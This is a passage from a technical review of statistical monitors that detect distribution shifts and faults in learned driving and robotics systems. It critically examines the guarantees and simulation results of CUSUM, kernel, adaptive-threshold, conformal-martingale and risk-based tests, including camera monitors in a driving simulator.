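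A threshold of 94 could not produce delays of 11 or 12 steps unless each reading provided extremely strong evidence. Calibrating to a common false-alarm level presumably changed the thresholds. If so, the simulations show how well a tuned monitor can perform, but not that the formula gives a chosen false-alarm rate. Even the undivided logarithm would not give that rate, because α is the error probability of one test, and CUSUM in effect starts a new test after every reset. With α and β at 0.05, the usual CUSUM guarantee is an MTFA of only 19 readings.

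Splitting the errors between two sums can also invalidate the CUSUM guarantee, even if both densities are correct. The guarantee requires the likelihood ratio to average at most 1 while nothing has changed. Suppose that in steady, busy traffic the monitor assigns 80 per cent of errors to the high-error mode, and that after a shift it would assign 98 per cent there. The smallest errors, which are evidence against a shift, go to the other sum. For the errors that remain, the likelihood ratio averages 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, before any shift, so the guarantee does not hold.

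Guo and Su write that Mode-Aware CUSUM preserves CUSUM's formal guarantees, and they cite their 2026 study for the false-alarm guarantee under switching. But the proofs in that study are for a different monitor without separate modes, thresholds or sums. Mode-Aware CUSUM may still work well, but an engineer would have to measure its false-alarm rate on long recordings of normal driving.

### Comparing blocks of errors with a reference

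The monitor in the 2026 study is DC-MMD (data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy). Guo and Su describe the errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches at random with fixed probabilities and each state produces readings from its own distribution. Here the two states are the low-error and high-error modes. A shift can change the errors within a mode or how often the modes switch.

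The monitor uses pairs of consecutive errors, (*e*_{t−1}, *e*_t), because single errors may not reveal a change in how the mode switches. If half of all errors are high, a histogram of single errors looks the same whether the mode changes at every step or once a minute. But almost every pair contains one low and one high error when the mode changes at every step, while most pairs contain two errors of the same kind when it changes once a minute.

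DC-MMD then measures how much a block of recent pairs differs from a reference set of pairs from normal driving. It uses a kernel, a function *k* that gives the similarity of two pairs. The similarity is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel distance *D*, or maximum mean discrepancy, between a block and the reference is given by

*D*² = (average similarity within the block) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

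If the block and the reference have the same distribution, the three averages cancel, apart from random variation. With a suitable kernel, any difference between the distributions gives a positive distance, so the engineer doesn't have to specify *g*. After each block of *m* errors, the monitor updates a CUSUM-like sum,

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + *D* − ζ),

and raises an alarm when *W* exceeds a threshold *b*. The offset ζ is there to cancel the distance that arises by chance in normal driving. Guo and Su use blocks of 50 errors, or five seconds at ten readings a second.

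### What the theorems require

Guo and Su took the method and its theory from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), who developed it in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* and tested it on faults in power systems. The false-alarm theorem has the form

MTFA ≥ *m* e^(*qb*),

where *q* is a positive constant that does not depend on the threshold. The delay theorem, as Guo and Su state it, is

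WADD ≤ *mb*/(√*d* − √*a*)² + *m*√*d*/(√*d* − √*a*).

Here *d* is the distance between the normal and shifted distributions minus the offset, and *a* is an allowance for random variation within a block. The bound applies when *d* is larger than *a*. Raising the threshold increases the delay bound proportionally and the MTFA bound exponentially, so the delay again grows at most with the logarithm of the MTFA. The original bound of Zhang, Sun and colleagues is *m* readings longer, to cover the rest of the block in which the change occurs. Guo and Su's version omits these readings, although their monitor also has to wait for that block to end.

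The original proof of the false-alarm theorem requires the offset ζ to exceed 2*a*. For blocks of 50 readings, *a* is at least √(2/49), or about 0.20, so the offset would have to be above 0.40. Guo and Su compare each block with a fixed reference instead of a second random sample, which should halve the requirement to about 0.20, but their offset is only 0.05.

They chose 0.05 because it is the average distance for blocks of normal driving. Subtracting the average leaves the sum with no drift, rather than the downward drift they claim. The sum then wanders, and the MTFA grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would require a threshold about ten times as high, and the delay would grow almost as much. A somewhat larger offset would give the sum a downward drift, but the detector would then miss small shifts.

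Persistent modes make the requirement stricter. If the mode has a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, it lasts 20 steps on average, so a block of 50 errors may contain mostly one mode and be far from the reference even though nothing is wrong. For blocks of 50, the formula for *a* gives at least 0.67. Reducing it to 0.20 would take blocks of about 550 errors, or 55 seconds. The theorem is conservative, and shorter blocks may work in practice, but a monitor can't estimate the normal mix of modes from a few seconds in one of them.

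### A delay shorter than the block

In simulated streams with normally distributed errors, Guo and Su report a delay of 17.5 steps for DC-MMD and 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. But a monitor that decides only at the end of each block of 50 errors can't have a worst-case delay that short, because a change on the first reading of a block can't trigger an alarm until the fiftieth. Even if changes were spread evenly over the block, the average wait for the next decision would be about 25 steps.

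A note on computing requirements mentions "recursive sliding-window" updates, which suggests an explanation. If the tested version recalculated the distance at every step from the latest 50 errors, it could raise an alarm before receiving 50 changed readings. But neighbouring windows would share 49 of their 50 errors, so the sum would count the same unusual stretch many times, and the theorems for separate blocks would not apply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues cite a false-alarm bound for overlapping blocks, but it holds only for large enough thresholds. In their simulated power grid, with blocks of five readings and an MTFA of about 13,500, separate blocks also detected a large change in the mean sooner, taking 5.8 readings compared with 7.3 for overlapping blocks.

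The comparison with Mode-Aware CUSUM is uncertain for another reason. In its own study, that test detected changes in 11 to 13 steps at an MTFA of more than 2,000 steps. Here it took 26.9 steps, although the MTFA limit is presumably only 100 steps. The looser limit should have made it faster, so the simulated streams in the two studies must have been quite different.

DC-MMD copes better with heavy-tailed errors than tests based on likelihoods do. One extreme error can do no more than make a pair unlike all the others, so its effect on the distance is limited. The delays were:

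| Test | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's *t* errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 26.9 | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| Ordinary CUSUM | 41.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

Both alternative distributions have heavier tails than the normal distribution. Under them, DC-MMD's delay rises by 17 and 18 per cent (6 and 9 in the study's text), and the ordinary CUSUM's by 38 and 52 per cent. With Laplace errors, Mode-Aware CUSUM's delay rises by 19 per cent, only slightly more than DC-MMD's.

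Without information about *g*, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps to detect the change and the much simpler robust CUSUM took 16.4. The false-alarm limit for this comparison was "MTFA ≈ 1". If that is a base-10 logarithm, a false alarm occurs about every ten steps on average, sooner than either test detects the change. The near tie is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare at a realistic limit.

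Guo and Su fitted a hidden Markov model to normal errors but did not include a CUSUM based on it. This test would calculate the probability of each mode from earlier errors, then predict the density of the next error as a weighted average of the two modes' densities. On a highway with a 5 per cent chance of switching modes, it would assign a low density to the first high error but a much higher density to a second, because it would by then predict that the high-error mode was likely to continue. The usual CUSUM guarantee would hold if the model of normal errors was right, which makes this test a natural baseline for DC-MMD.

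### When the monitor adapts to the fault

A monitor that does not adapt can raise persistent false alarms after operating conditions change, according to *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026). The paper proposes suspending anomaly decisions after such a change and retraining the monitor on data from the new conditions. But if the change is itself a fault, the retrained monitor will treat that fault as normal.

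A slow fault can have the same effect without any retraining. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple monitor that raises its threshold after each alarm and lowers it a little after each reading without one:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 − α) after an alarm,
new threshold = old threshold − η × α otherwise.

As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run share of readings that trigger an alarm is α, whatever happens to the scores. Atarmla's simulations use α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, with scores that have a standard deviation of 1. A sudden, lasting rise of 3 produces 60 extra alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to 10 per cent. A steady rise of *c* per reading raises the rate to α + *c*/η for as long as it continues. If the scores rise by 0.0005 per reading, the rate is 11 per cent. After an hour at ten readings a second, the scores would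 be 18 standard deviations higher, but the rate would still be 11 per cent.

In one simulated run, a sudden rise of 4 standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26 per cent, but a gradual rise to 8 standard deviations never pushed it above 14 per cent. The gradual fault was harder to detect because the threshold rose with it.

Part of this blindness is avoidable, because the threshold's adjustments make the alarm rate much steadier than it would be if alarms were independent. Over 800 readings, the rate varies by about 0.4 percentage points, while the usual formula for independent events gives 1.06. Atarmla tested a second monitor that tracks the alarm rate. At the slowest drift in this comparison, 0.0006 per reading, the monitor detected every drift with limits based on the correct figure and none with limits based on the usual formula. Neither version raised a false alarm in 40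 runs. An engineer could also watch the threshold itself, since its rise reveals the drift.

The remaining blind spot affects every monitor that must tolerate normal drift. Suppose that prediction errors normally rise or fall by up to 0.1 metres a minute as traffic thickens or thins. If a fault adds 0.2 metres a minute while thinning traffic subtracts 0.1, the errors rise by 0.1 metres a minute, as they would in thickening traffic. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms in thickening traffic will therefore rarely detect this fault. Atarmla proves that the same holds for any fault that changes the errors at up to twice the tolerated rate, however large the fault becomes. This is a worst case, as the fault would be easier to detect if traffic stayed constant. The proof also assumes that normal errors can drift without limit. On real roads they stay within some range, so a monitor can detect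 a fault that pushes them well outside it, however slowly the fault grows.

Mode-Aware CUSUM and DC-MMD are less prone to this problem because both compare errors with distributions fitted before the drive. But Mode-Aware CUSUM can mistake a fault for a change of mode. If snow on a highway raises errors to the level typical of a busy junction, the monitor assigns them to the high-error mode, where they look normal. DC-MMD could detect the absence of low errors, but it would have trouble distinguishing this from a long spell in heavy traffic, when low errors would also be missing. Guo and Su also suggest scaling DC-MMD's distances by their recent variation, which could make it less sensitive during a fault that increases that variation.

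One remedy is to adapt only to readings that look normal. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) keeps a separate threshold for each operating condition of a machine and excludes large anomaly scores when updating it. This prevents a sudden fault from raising the threshold. A slow fault can still go undetected, because the threshold is designed to follow gradual drift.

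### When the predictor adapts

A predictor that keeps learning while in use can also hide a shift from its monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports that forecasting models that learn from new data adapted to a shift within 96 steps, the length of one forecast, so a monitor with one score every 96 steps received at most one raised score. Running 96 monitors in parallel brought an alarm within 15 steps, but also 260 to 280 false alarms in each run without a shift.

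Adaptation can also cause false alarms. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), a classifier made of many decision trees replaced some of them needlessly when the data were noisy. The new trees had little training and made more errors, which the monitor wrongly flagged as further shifts. On one test with a single real change, the monitor raised 86 alarms, compared with 7 when it was used with a classifier that did not replace its trees. A missed alarm may do no harm if the adjustment keeps the forecasts accurate. But the operator may still want to know that conditions have changed, and monitoring the inputs or the adjustments could show this.

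### Drift too slow or too harmful to detect

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested gradual sensor faults on simulated robots. Hong trained a model to predict each robot's next sensor readings, then added a growing error to the velocity readings after 300 of 1,000 steps. For every robot and type of monitor, the detection rate rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% as the drift became faster. Unlike Atarmla's threshold, these monitors used a fixed baseline from before the fault. They missed the slowest drifts, probably because the drift stayed small compared with normal prediction errors until the run ended. A longer run might have revealed them.

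Some faults caused failures before the monitors could react. With a drift of 0.05 per step, a one-legged hopping robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the monitors needed about 50 steps of data. This robot is an extreme case because it often fell even with almost no drift, and two sturdier robots did not have the problem. For a fragile system, though, a test that waits for more data before raising an alarm would make the problem worse.

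### A fixed worst case instead of adaptation

A monitor can also tolerate changing conditions without learning from them. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2023) study shifts after which the distribution keeps changing in ways the engineer does not know exactly. They prove that a test designed for the least favourable of the possible distributions is optimal in the worst case, if such a distribution exists. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes*, Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) extend the approach to several streams of readings whose distributions also vary before the change, and give examples from aviation.

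For a car, the simplest version would use the errors in the busiest normal traffic as the baseline everywhere. If larger errors always count as stronger evidence of a shift, quieter traffic can only make false alarms rarer, so the CUSUM guarantee holds without any estimate of the mode. But the monitor can miss shifts in quieter traffic, as in the opening example, where the junction's monitor missed a doubling of errors on the highway. An engineer could accept such misses if errors of 2 metres are as safe on the highway as at the junction, but at highway speeds they may not be.

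## Martingale tests and their use on driving cameras

A CUSUM test needs a density for normal readings, and a small error in that density can multiply its false alarms. Conformal tests need no density. They use only the rank of each new reading among earlier ones and assume only that normal readings are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent readings from any fixed distribution meet this condition. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) dates the first attempt to detect changes this way to 2005. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues used such tests to decide when a prediction model needs retraining.

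### From ranks to bets

Suppose that a monitor has stored nine prediction errors from normal driving, and that only one of them is larger than the newest error. If all ten errors are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. Its conformal p-value is

p = (number of scores above the new one + θ × number of scores equal to it) / (number of all scores),

where the last two counts include the new score itself and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Here p is (1 + θ)/10, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The random number makes p uniform, or equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If each new score then joins the stored ones, successive p-values are also independent. After a shift that raises the scores, small p-values become more common.

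A martingale test combines this evidence by tracking the stake of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A betting function *f*(p) gives the factor by which the stake changes. Its average over uniform p-values must be 1, so that the bets are fair while nothing has changed. With *f*(p) = 0.5/√p, for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Because the bets are fair, the expected stake after the next reading equals the present stake, which makes the stake a martingale.

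Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that the stake ever reaches a threshold *C*. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches *C*. The expected stake at any later time is still 1, because every bet made before stopping is fair. The runs that have reached *C* contribute at least *C* times their probability to this expected value, and the other runs contribute at least zero. The probability of ever reaching *C* is therefore at most 1/*C*. A threshold of 100 keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below 1 per cent for any distribution of normal readings.

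Here is the bet 0.5/√p on ten invented p-values, with a shift at reading 6:

| Reading | p-value | Factor | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 0.0025 | 10 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 135 (alarm) |

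A single reading can raise a stake of 1 to 100 only if its p-value is 0.000025 or less, so the test responds mainly to runs of unusual readings. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore recommends ordinary conformal methods for finding single odd readings and martingales for judging whether the whole stream still behaves as before.

The guarantee holds for any score, but the delay depends heavily on the choice of score. Vovk and colleagues trained several models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. With a neural network and a threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed error and 88 when it was the absolute error. With a support vector regressor instead of a neural network, removing the sign lengthened the delay from 156 to 720. The displacement errors that Guo and colleagues used for cars also have no sign,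 so a score that kept the direction of the error might detect some shifts sooner. The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, was the distance from each wine's measurements to the nearest training example. This score ignores the model's errors, so it would also react to a shift that did no harm.

### The cost of a late change

During normal operation, the stake shrinks in a typical run, and its expected value stays at 1 only because it becomes enormous in rare runs. With the bet 0.5/√p, the logarithm of the stake falls by 0.19 per normal reading on average, equivalent to a loss of about 18 per cent each time. After an hour at ten readings a second, the stake is around 10 to the power −3,020. If the scores then rise by one standard deviation, the logarithm gains about 0.42 per reading, and the stake takes 27 minutes to return to 1. This assumes that the stored scores stay fixed. If scores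 from the changed readings are added to them, the new conditions gradually come to look normal and recovery takes longer. Vovk and colleagues saw some of their stakes stop growing for this reason.

A larger or smaller bet changes these figures but does not remove the problem. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the bet matches the change exactly. When the change comes late, the delay is still almost certain to be at least about 9 per cent of the time before the change. After ten hours of normal driving, that would be about 54 minutes.

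This is a serious objection to the plain martingale test, because most shifts on a vehicle will come after long normal operation. Sequential tests can avoid it by adding a new gambler with a stake of 1 at every reading, as in the argument for CUSUM. Vovk and colleagues describe two versions. Conformal CUSUM divides the current stake by its lowest earlier value, and conformal Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the ratios of the current stake to each earlier value. In the ten-reading example, the lowest stake is 0.26, after reading 5. The next four readings multiply it by 208, so conformal CUSUM raises the alarm at reading 9, one reading earlier than the plain test.

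In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. With new money arriving at every reading, some gambler will eventually reach *C* by luck, so a threshold of *C* no longer limits the lifetime false-alarm probability. It only guarantees an MTFA of at least *C* readings, as *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) confirms for both versions. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 100 guarantees an MTFA of only ten seconds. A threshold of one million guarantees 27.8 hours and adds about 22 readings, or 2.2 seconds, to the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation.

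Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this argument well beyond ranks. They call a statistic *M* an e-detector if, while nothing has changed,

E∞[*M*_τ] ≤ E∞[τ]

for every alarm rule τ. If the monitor raises its alarm when *M* reaches *C*, the left side is at least *C*, so the MTFA on the right is too. The proof needs no independence between readings. Any bet will do if its expected factor, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 while nothing has changed. When the threshold is simply *C*, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts form, because it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM form.

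As Shin and colleagues note, an operator who insists on a lifetime limit can also restart the bets, as long as the gamblers share a single dollar. The gambler who joins at reading *k* might receive 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of it, since these shares add up to 1. After an hour at ten readings a second, a new gambler receives less than a billionth of a dollar. But the stake grows exponentially after a shift, so it makes up for the small start in only about 50 readings, or 5 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for the plain test.

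However, dividing by an earlier stake does not always restart the test completely. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider a gambler who spreads money over several kinds of bet because the shift is unknown. During normal operation every bet loses, but the riskiest loses fastest, so nearly all the remaining money ends up on the least risky one. A test that only divides by the earlier stake keeps this allocation. The bet that would profit from the shift then starts with almost nothing, and the delay can grow with the square root of the required MTFA instead of its logarithm. The Simple Jumper, the strategy that Vovk and colleagues used, is less prone to this problem because it redistributes 1 per cent of the money among its bets at every step.

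Bhattacharyya and Ramdas solve it by giving each new gambler the original allocation. They also let the monitor learn a suitable score from the data. For independent readings, the delay then approaches ln γ / *D* for large γ, the same as for a CUSUM test that knows both densities. In their simulation with a lifetime limit of 5 per cent and a rise of 1.2 standard deviations, the median delay at the latest change point was about 350 times shorter for a restarted test with a fixed score than for the plain martingale.

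### Alarms only when performance suffers

A conformal test can react to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes a test that raises an alarm only when a model has become worse by more than a chosen tolerance. The engineer defines a loss for each prediction. For a network that estimates distance, the loss might be 1 if the estimate is more than two metres off and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss, which in this example is the probability of an error of more than two metres.

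From labelled normal data, the monitor calculates an upper confidence limit for the normal risk. During operation it keeps a lower confidence limit for the average risk so far, using limits that hold at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when

lower limit for the risk in operation > upper limit for the normal risk + tolerance.

If the average risk stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. This δ is usually split equally between the two confidence limits. The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent readings, but the distribution of the readings may drift.

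The test uses the average since the start, so earlier normal readings dilute a late shift. Suppose that 10 per cent of estimates are large misses in normal driving, that the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and that fog raises the rate to 30 per cent after an hour. The average passes 15 per cent only after another 20 minutes, even if the monitor knows every rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same remedy as for martingales, starting a new test at every reading. This limits the MTFA instead of the lifetime probability. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection scheme to harmful shifts, and its expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still tracks the average risk over all time steps so far, so it would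 also be slow after a long normal period.

These tests need labels, meaning the correct outputs. For a trajectory predictor, labels are available within seconds, once the other vehicles have moved, but for a network that estimates distance from camera images, they may never be. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* therefore trains a second model to estimate the first model's error from the input alone. It uses labelled data to set a threshold on the estimated error, chosen so that few inputs above it have a low true error. The monitor then tracks the share of inputs above that threshold.

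The second model only has to rank most readings correctly. In tests on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in the errors, but the flagged readings included 40 to 90 per cent of those with high errors. After a shift, the proportion of flagged readings with low errors was nearly always below 25 per cent, though it sometimes reached 40 per cent.

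The test limits the lifetime probability of an alarm while the average share of high errors stays within the tolerance. This guarantee assumes that readings the second model flags despite a low true error do not become more common on average than they were in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. It could still fail badly in a car. Light fog, for example, could make the second model rate every image as difficult while the distance estimates remained good, and without labels nobody would notice during the drive.

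Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try a different way to ignore mild shifts, which is to adjust the ranks. If rainy images have become three times as common relative to dry ones, each stored score from a rainy image counts three times as much in the p-value. As long as the model performs as well in rain as it used to, the weighted p-values stay uniform and the stake does not grow. The stake grows if the relation between inputs and right answers changes, or if the new inputs are too unlike the stored ones for any weights to help. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, triggers the adjustment and helps distinguish these two causes.

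On medical expenditure data with a harmless shift, the ordinary conformal test raised alarms and the weighted one did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared delays after harmful shifts on three datasets. With a 1 per cent lifetime limit, the weighted martingales took 116, 190 and 173 readings, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test took 537, 603 and 803. With both tests restarted and an MTFA of 20,000, the delays were 102, 156 and 143 for the weighted martingales and 111, 154 and 193 for the risk test. The gap nearly closes on two of the three datasets, so much of the first difference probably came from the diluted average. But the restarted risk test is impractical on a long drive, because its computing time grows with the square of the number of readings.

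### Camera monitors in a driving simulator

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an early conformal monitor for driving cameras and tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In their first experiment, a car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away. A neural network estimates the distance from 20 camera images a second, and a controller uses the estimates to stop the car one to three metres short. They trained the network on 8,160 images with rain set between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle. The simulated rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip.

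Cai and Koutsoukos compared two ways of scoring an image. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a distribution over short codes and rebuilds images from them. For each camera frame, the monitor draws *N* codes, rebuilds *N* images and measures how much each one differs from the original, because the network tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. It compares these differences with 2,040 stored scores to get *N* p-values, then calculates the stake

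*M* = ∫ ∏ εp_k^(ε−1) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1.

The integral spreads the gambler's money over bets with every ε from near 0 (very bold) to 1 (no bet). With ε = 0.5 alone, the bet would be 0.5/√p. The stake resets to 1 at every frame. A CUSUM-type sum adds up log *M* minus an offset δ, resets to zero when it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ.

The second score uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network to map all normal images close to a single point. An image's score is its distance from that point. Each frame gives one p-value, the stake is computed from the p-values of the last *N* frames, and the alarm goes off when the logarithm of the stake exceeds τ.

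The experiment had 200 runs. In 108 of them the rain stayed within the training range, and in 92 it gradually rose above 20. Neither monitor missed a shift at any setting:

| Monitor | *N* | Setting | False alarms in 108 runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 17.9 frames (0.90 s) |
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 19.8 frames (0.99 s) |
| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 6, τ = 156 | 0 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) |
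| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 10, τ = 106 | 0 | 19.3 frames (0.97 s) |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 16, τ = 250 | 2 | 17.6 frames (0.88 s) |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 18.5 frames (0.92 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | τ = 8 | 2 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | τ = 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
| SVDD | 10 | τ = 12 | 1 | 14.4 frames (0.72 s) |
| SVDD | 10 | τ = 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | τ = 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |
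| SVDD | 20 | τ = 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

SVDD with a window of 20 frames did best. Raising its threshold from 16 to 17 removed the only false alarm and added just over one frame of delay. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 18 metres during the average delay of 0.66 seconds. Part of this delay comes from the design of the experiment, which measures it from the moment the rain level passes 20, when the images hardly differ from the training images. The rain level then rises by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so it is one to seven points higher by the time of an average alarm.

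The false-alarm results are limited evidence because the 108 normal runs last about seven seconds each, which is only 13 minutes of driving in total. Having no false alarms in that time is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an MTFA of only just over four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose settings that gave an average delay below 25 frames, and they do not mention using separate runs to find them, so results on new runs might be somewhat worse.

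Computing time also rules out some settings. With *N* = 20, the autoencoder needs 75 milliseconds per frame on the computer used in the experiment, which is too slow because a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. With *N* = 10 it takes 37 milliseconds, and SVDD takes about 2 milliseconds whatever the window size. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless describe both methods as fast enough for real-time use.

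The second experiment used a network that steers the car directly from camera images, ten times a second. The shift was an attack in which black lines painted on the road misled the network at a right turn. The monitors had only 506 training images and 127 stored scores. They detected the attack in all 105 runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos report no detection delay and no false-alarm figure for unpainted roads. A monitor that was always in alarm would also detect all 105 attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the monitors can tell painted roads from normal ones. The car did not crash in the other 36 runs, so a correct alarm about unfamiliar images does not always mean that the car is about to fail.

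Some attacks change the network's output a lot but alter the image so slightly that they are hard to detect from its appearance. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020), the autoencoder therefore also estimates the distance and uses that estimate to rebuild the image. If an attack makes a nearby car seem 100 metres away, the rebuilt image should match the original poorly. In the braking simulation, this monitor detected such attacks with a short delay.

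### Why successive frames are a problem

Exchangeability is a poor assumption for video. Suppose a car passes through a series of normal scenes, each lasting five seconds (50 frames at ten a second), and all frames in a scene have nearly the same p-value. With the bet 0.5/√p, a scene with a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by about nine billion. A conformal CUSUM with a threshold of one million would have an MTFA of at least 27.8 hours if the frames were exchangeable. Here it raises an alarm in any scene with a p-value below 0.144, which is about one scene in seven, or one every 35 seconds. A higher threshold would help only a little, because the stake grows exponentially throughout each unusual scene.

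Spacing the frames further apart would not fully solve the problem, because even an ordinary rainy drive differs from the stored mixture of drives. The p-values can stay low throughout a rainy drive and set off a false alarm, even if they are uniform on average over many drives.

Cai and Koutsoukos recognise that camera frames are correlated in time. For SVDD, they use a short window and assume that its frames are exchangeable because they differ only by random disturbances. They concede that the p-values may still be neither independent nor uniform. Exchangeability within the window is also not enough, because the p-values come from comparing its frames with stored images from other moments. Ten almost identical frames are exchangeable with one another, but if one looks unusual compared with the stored images, the other nine do too.

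The autoencoder has the same problem within a single frame. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the *N* p-values as independent because the monitor draws the codes independently, but all the rebuilt images come from one original. If all ten p-values are 0.1, the stake rises to about 37. With independent p-values, this would happen in at most one normal frame in 37, but here it could happen in one in ten. (If a new score exceeds all the stored ones, their formula as written also gives a p-value of zero, and so an infinite stake. Counting the new score among them, as Vovk and colleagues do, avoids this.) The offset δ and the threshold can compensate for such dependence, but then the false-alarm rate depends on how well the engineer tuned these settings, and Ville's inequality no longer bounds it.

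A monitor can instead combine the p-values in a window by a method that allows for dependence between them, such as taking their harmonic mean. One memory-based monitor does this for the same braking task. It stores about 140 typical training images and scores each camera image by its distance from the most similar stored image. In 100 test runs, 26 of them normal, it detected every case of heavy rain without a false alarm. In a harder test, on laser scans from a small race car, it warned before about three quarters of the crashes but also gave a false warning in about 18 per cent of the runs without a crash.

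The harmonic mean is fairly robust to correlation, though not exact under every kind of dependence. Even when it works as intended, it limits the risk only for each window. With a limit of 1 per cent per window and 20 new windows a second, one for each frame, the bound for dependent readings described earlier guarantees an MTFA of only about 50 windows, or 2.5 seconds. The actual MTFA may be much longer, but the engineer would have to measure it.

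Weighted martingales can allow for more rain in the data, but they do not account for the similarity between neighbouring frames either. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem after finding a counterexample with three readings. The corrected version requires that the order of past values give no further information about the next value once the past values themselves are known. Video fails this condition because the next frame resembles the latest frame more than an earlier one.

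E-detectors offer a guarantee that can hold within a drive, if the engineer replaces the ranks with a limit on the expected error. Let *e* be a prediction error and μ the largest average error that counts as normal. The bet

1 + λ(*e* − μ), with λ between 0 and 1/μ,

never makes the stake negative, because errors can't be negative. It is fair or unfavourable whenever the expected next error, given everything seen so far, is at most μ. Correlation between frames then does no harm to the MTFA guarantee. Shin and colleagues used a related test on the score differences of a basketball team over eight seasons, without assuming that the games were independent or had the same distribution. With a guaranteed MTFA of 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season.

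For a car, μ is hard to choose. If errors average 1 metre overall but 2.5 metres just after a large error, μ must be at least 2.5 metres. The monitor will then not detect a fault that raises the overall average from 1 metre to 2. An engineer can lower μ by predicting each error from the previous ones and betting only on the unexpected part, but this again requires a good model of normal driving.

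Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict whether a system will stay safe instead of testing whether its data have changed. They argue that unfamiliar inputs often do no harm, and show that a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart coped with poles of unfamiliar weight. Their monitor predicts whether a race car will soon collide and puts an interval around the predicted safety margin. The monitor adjusts the interval's width after each step, much like the self-calibrating threshold that Atarmla analysed.

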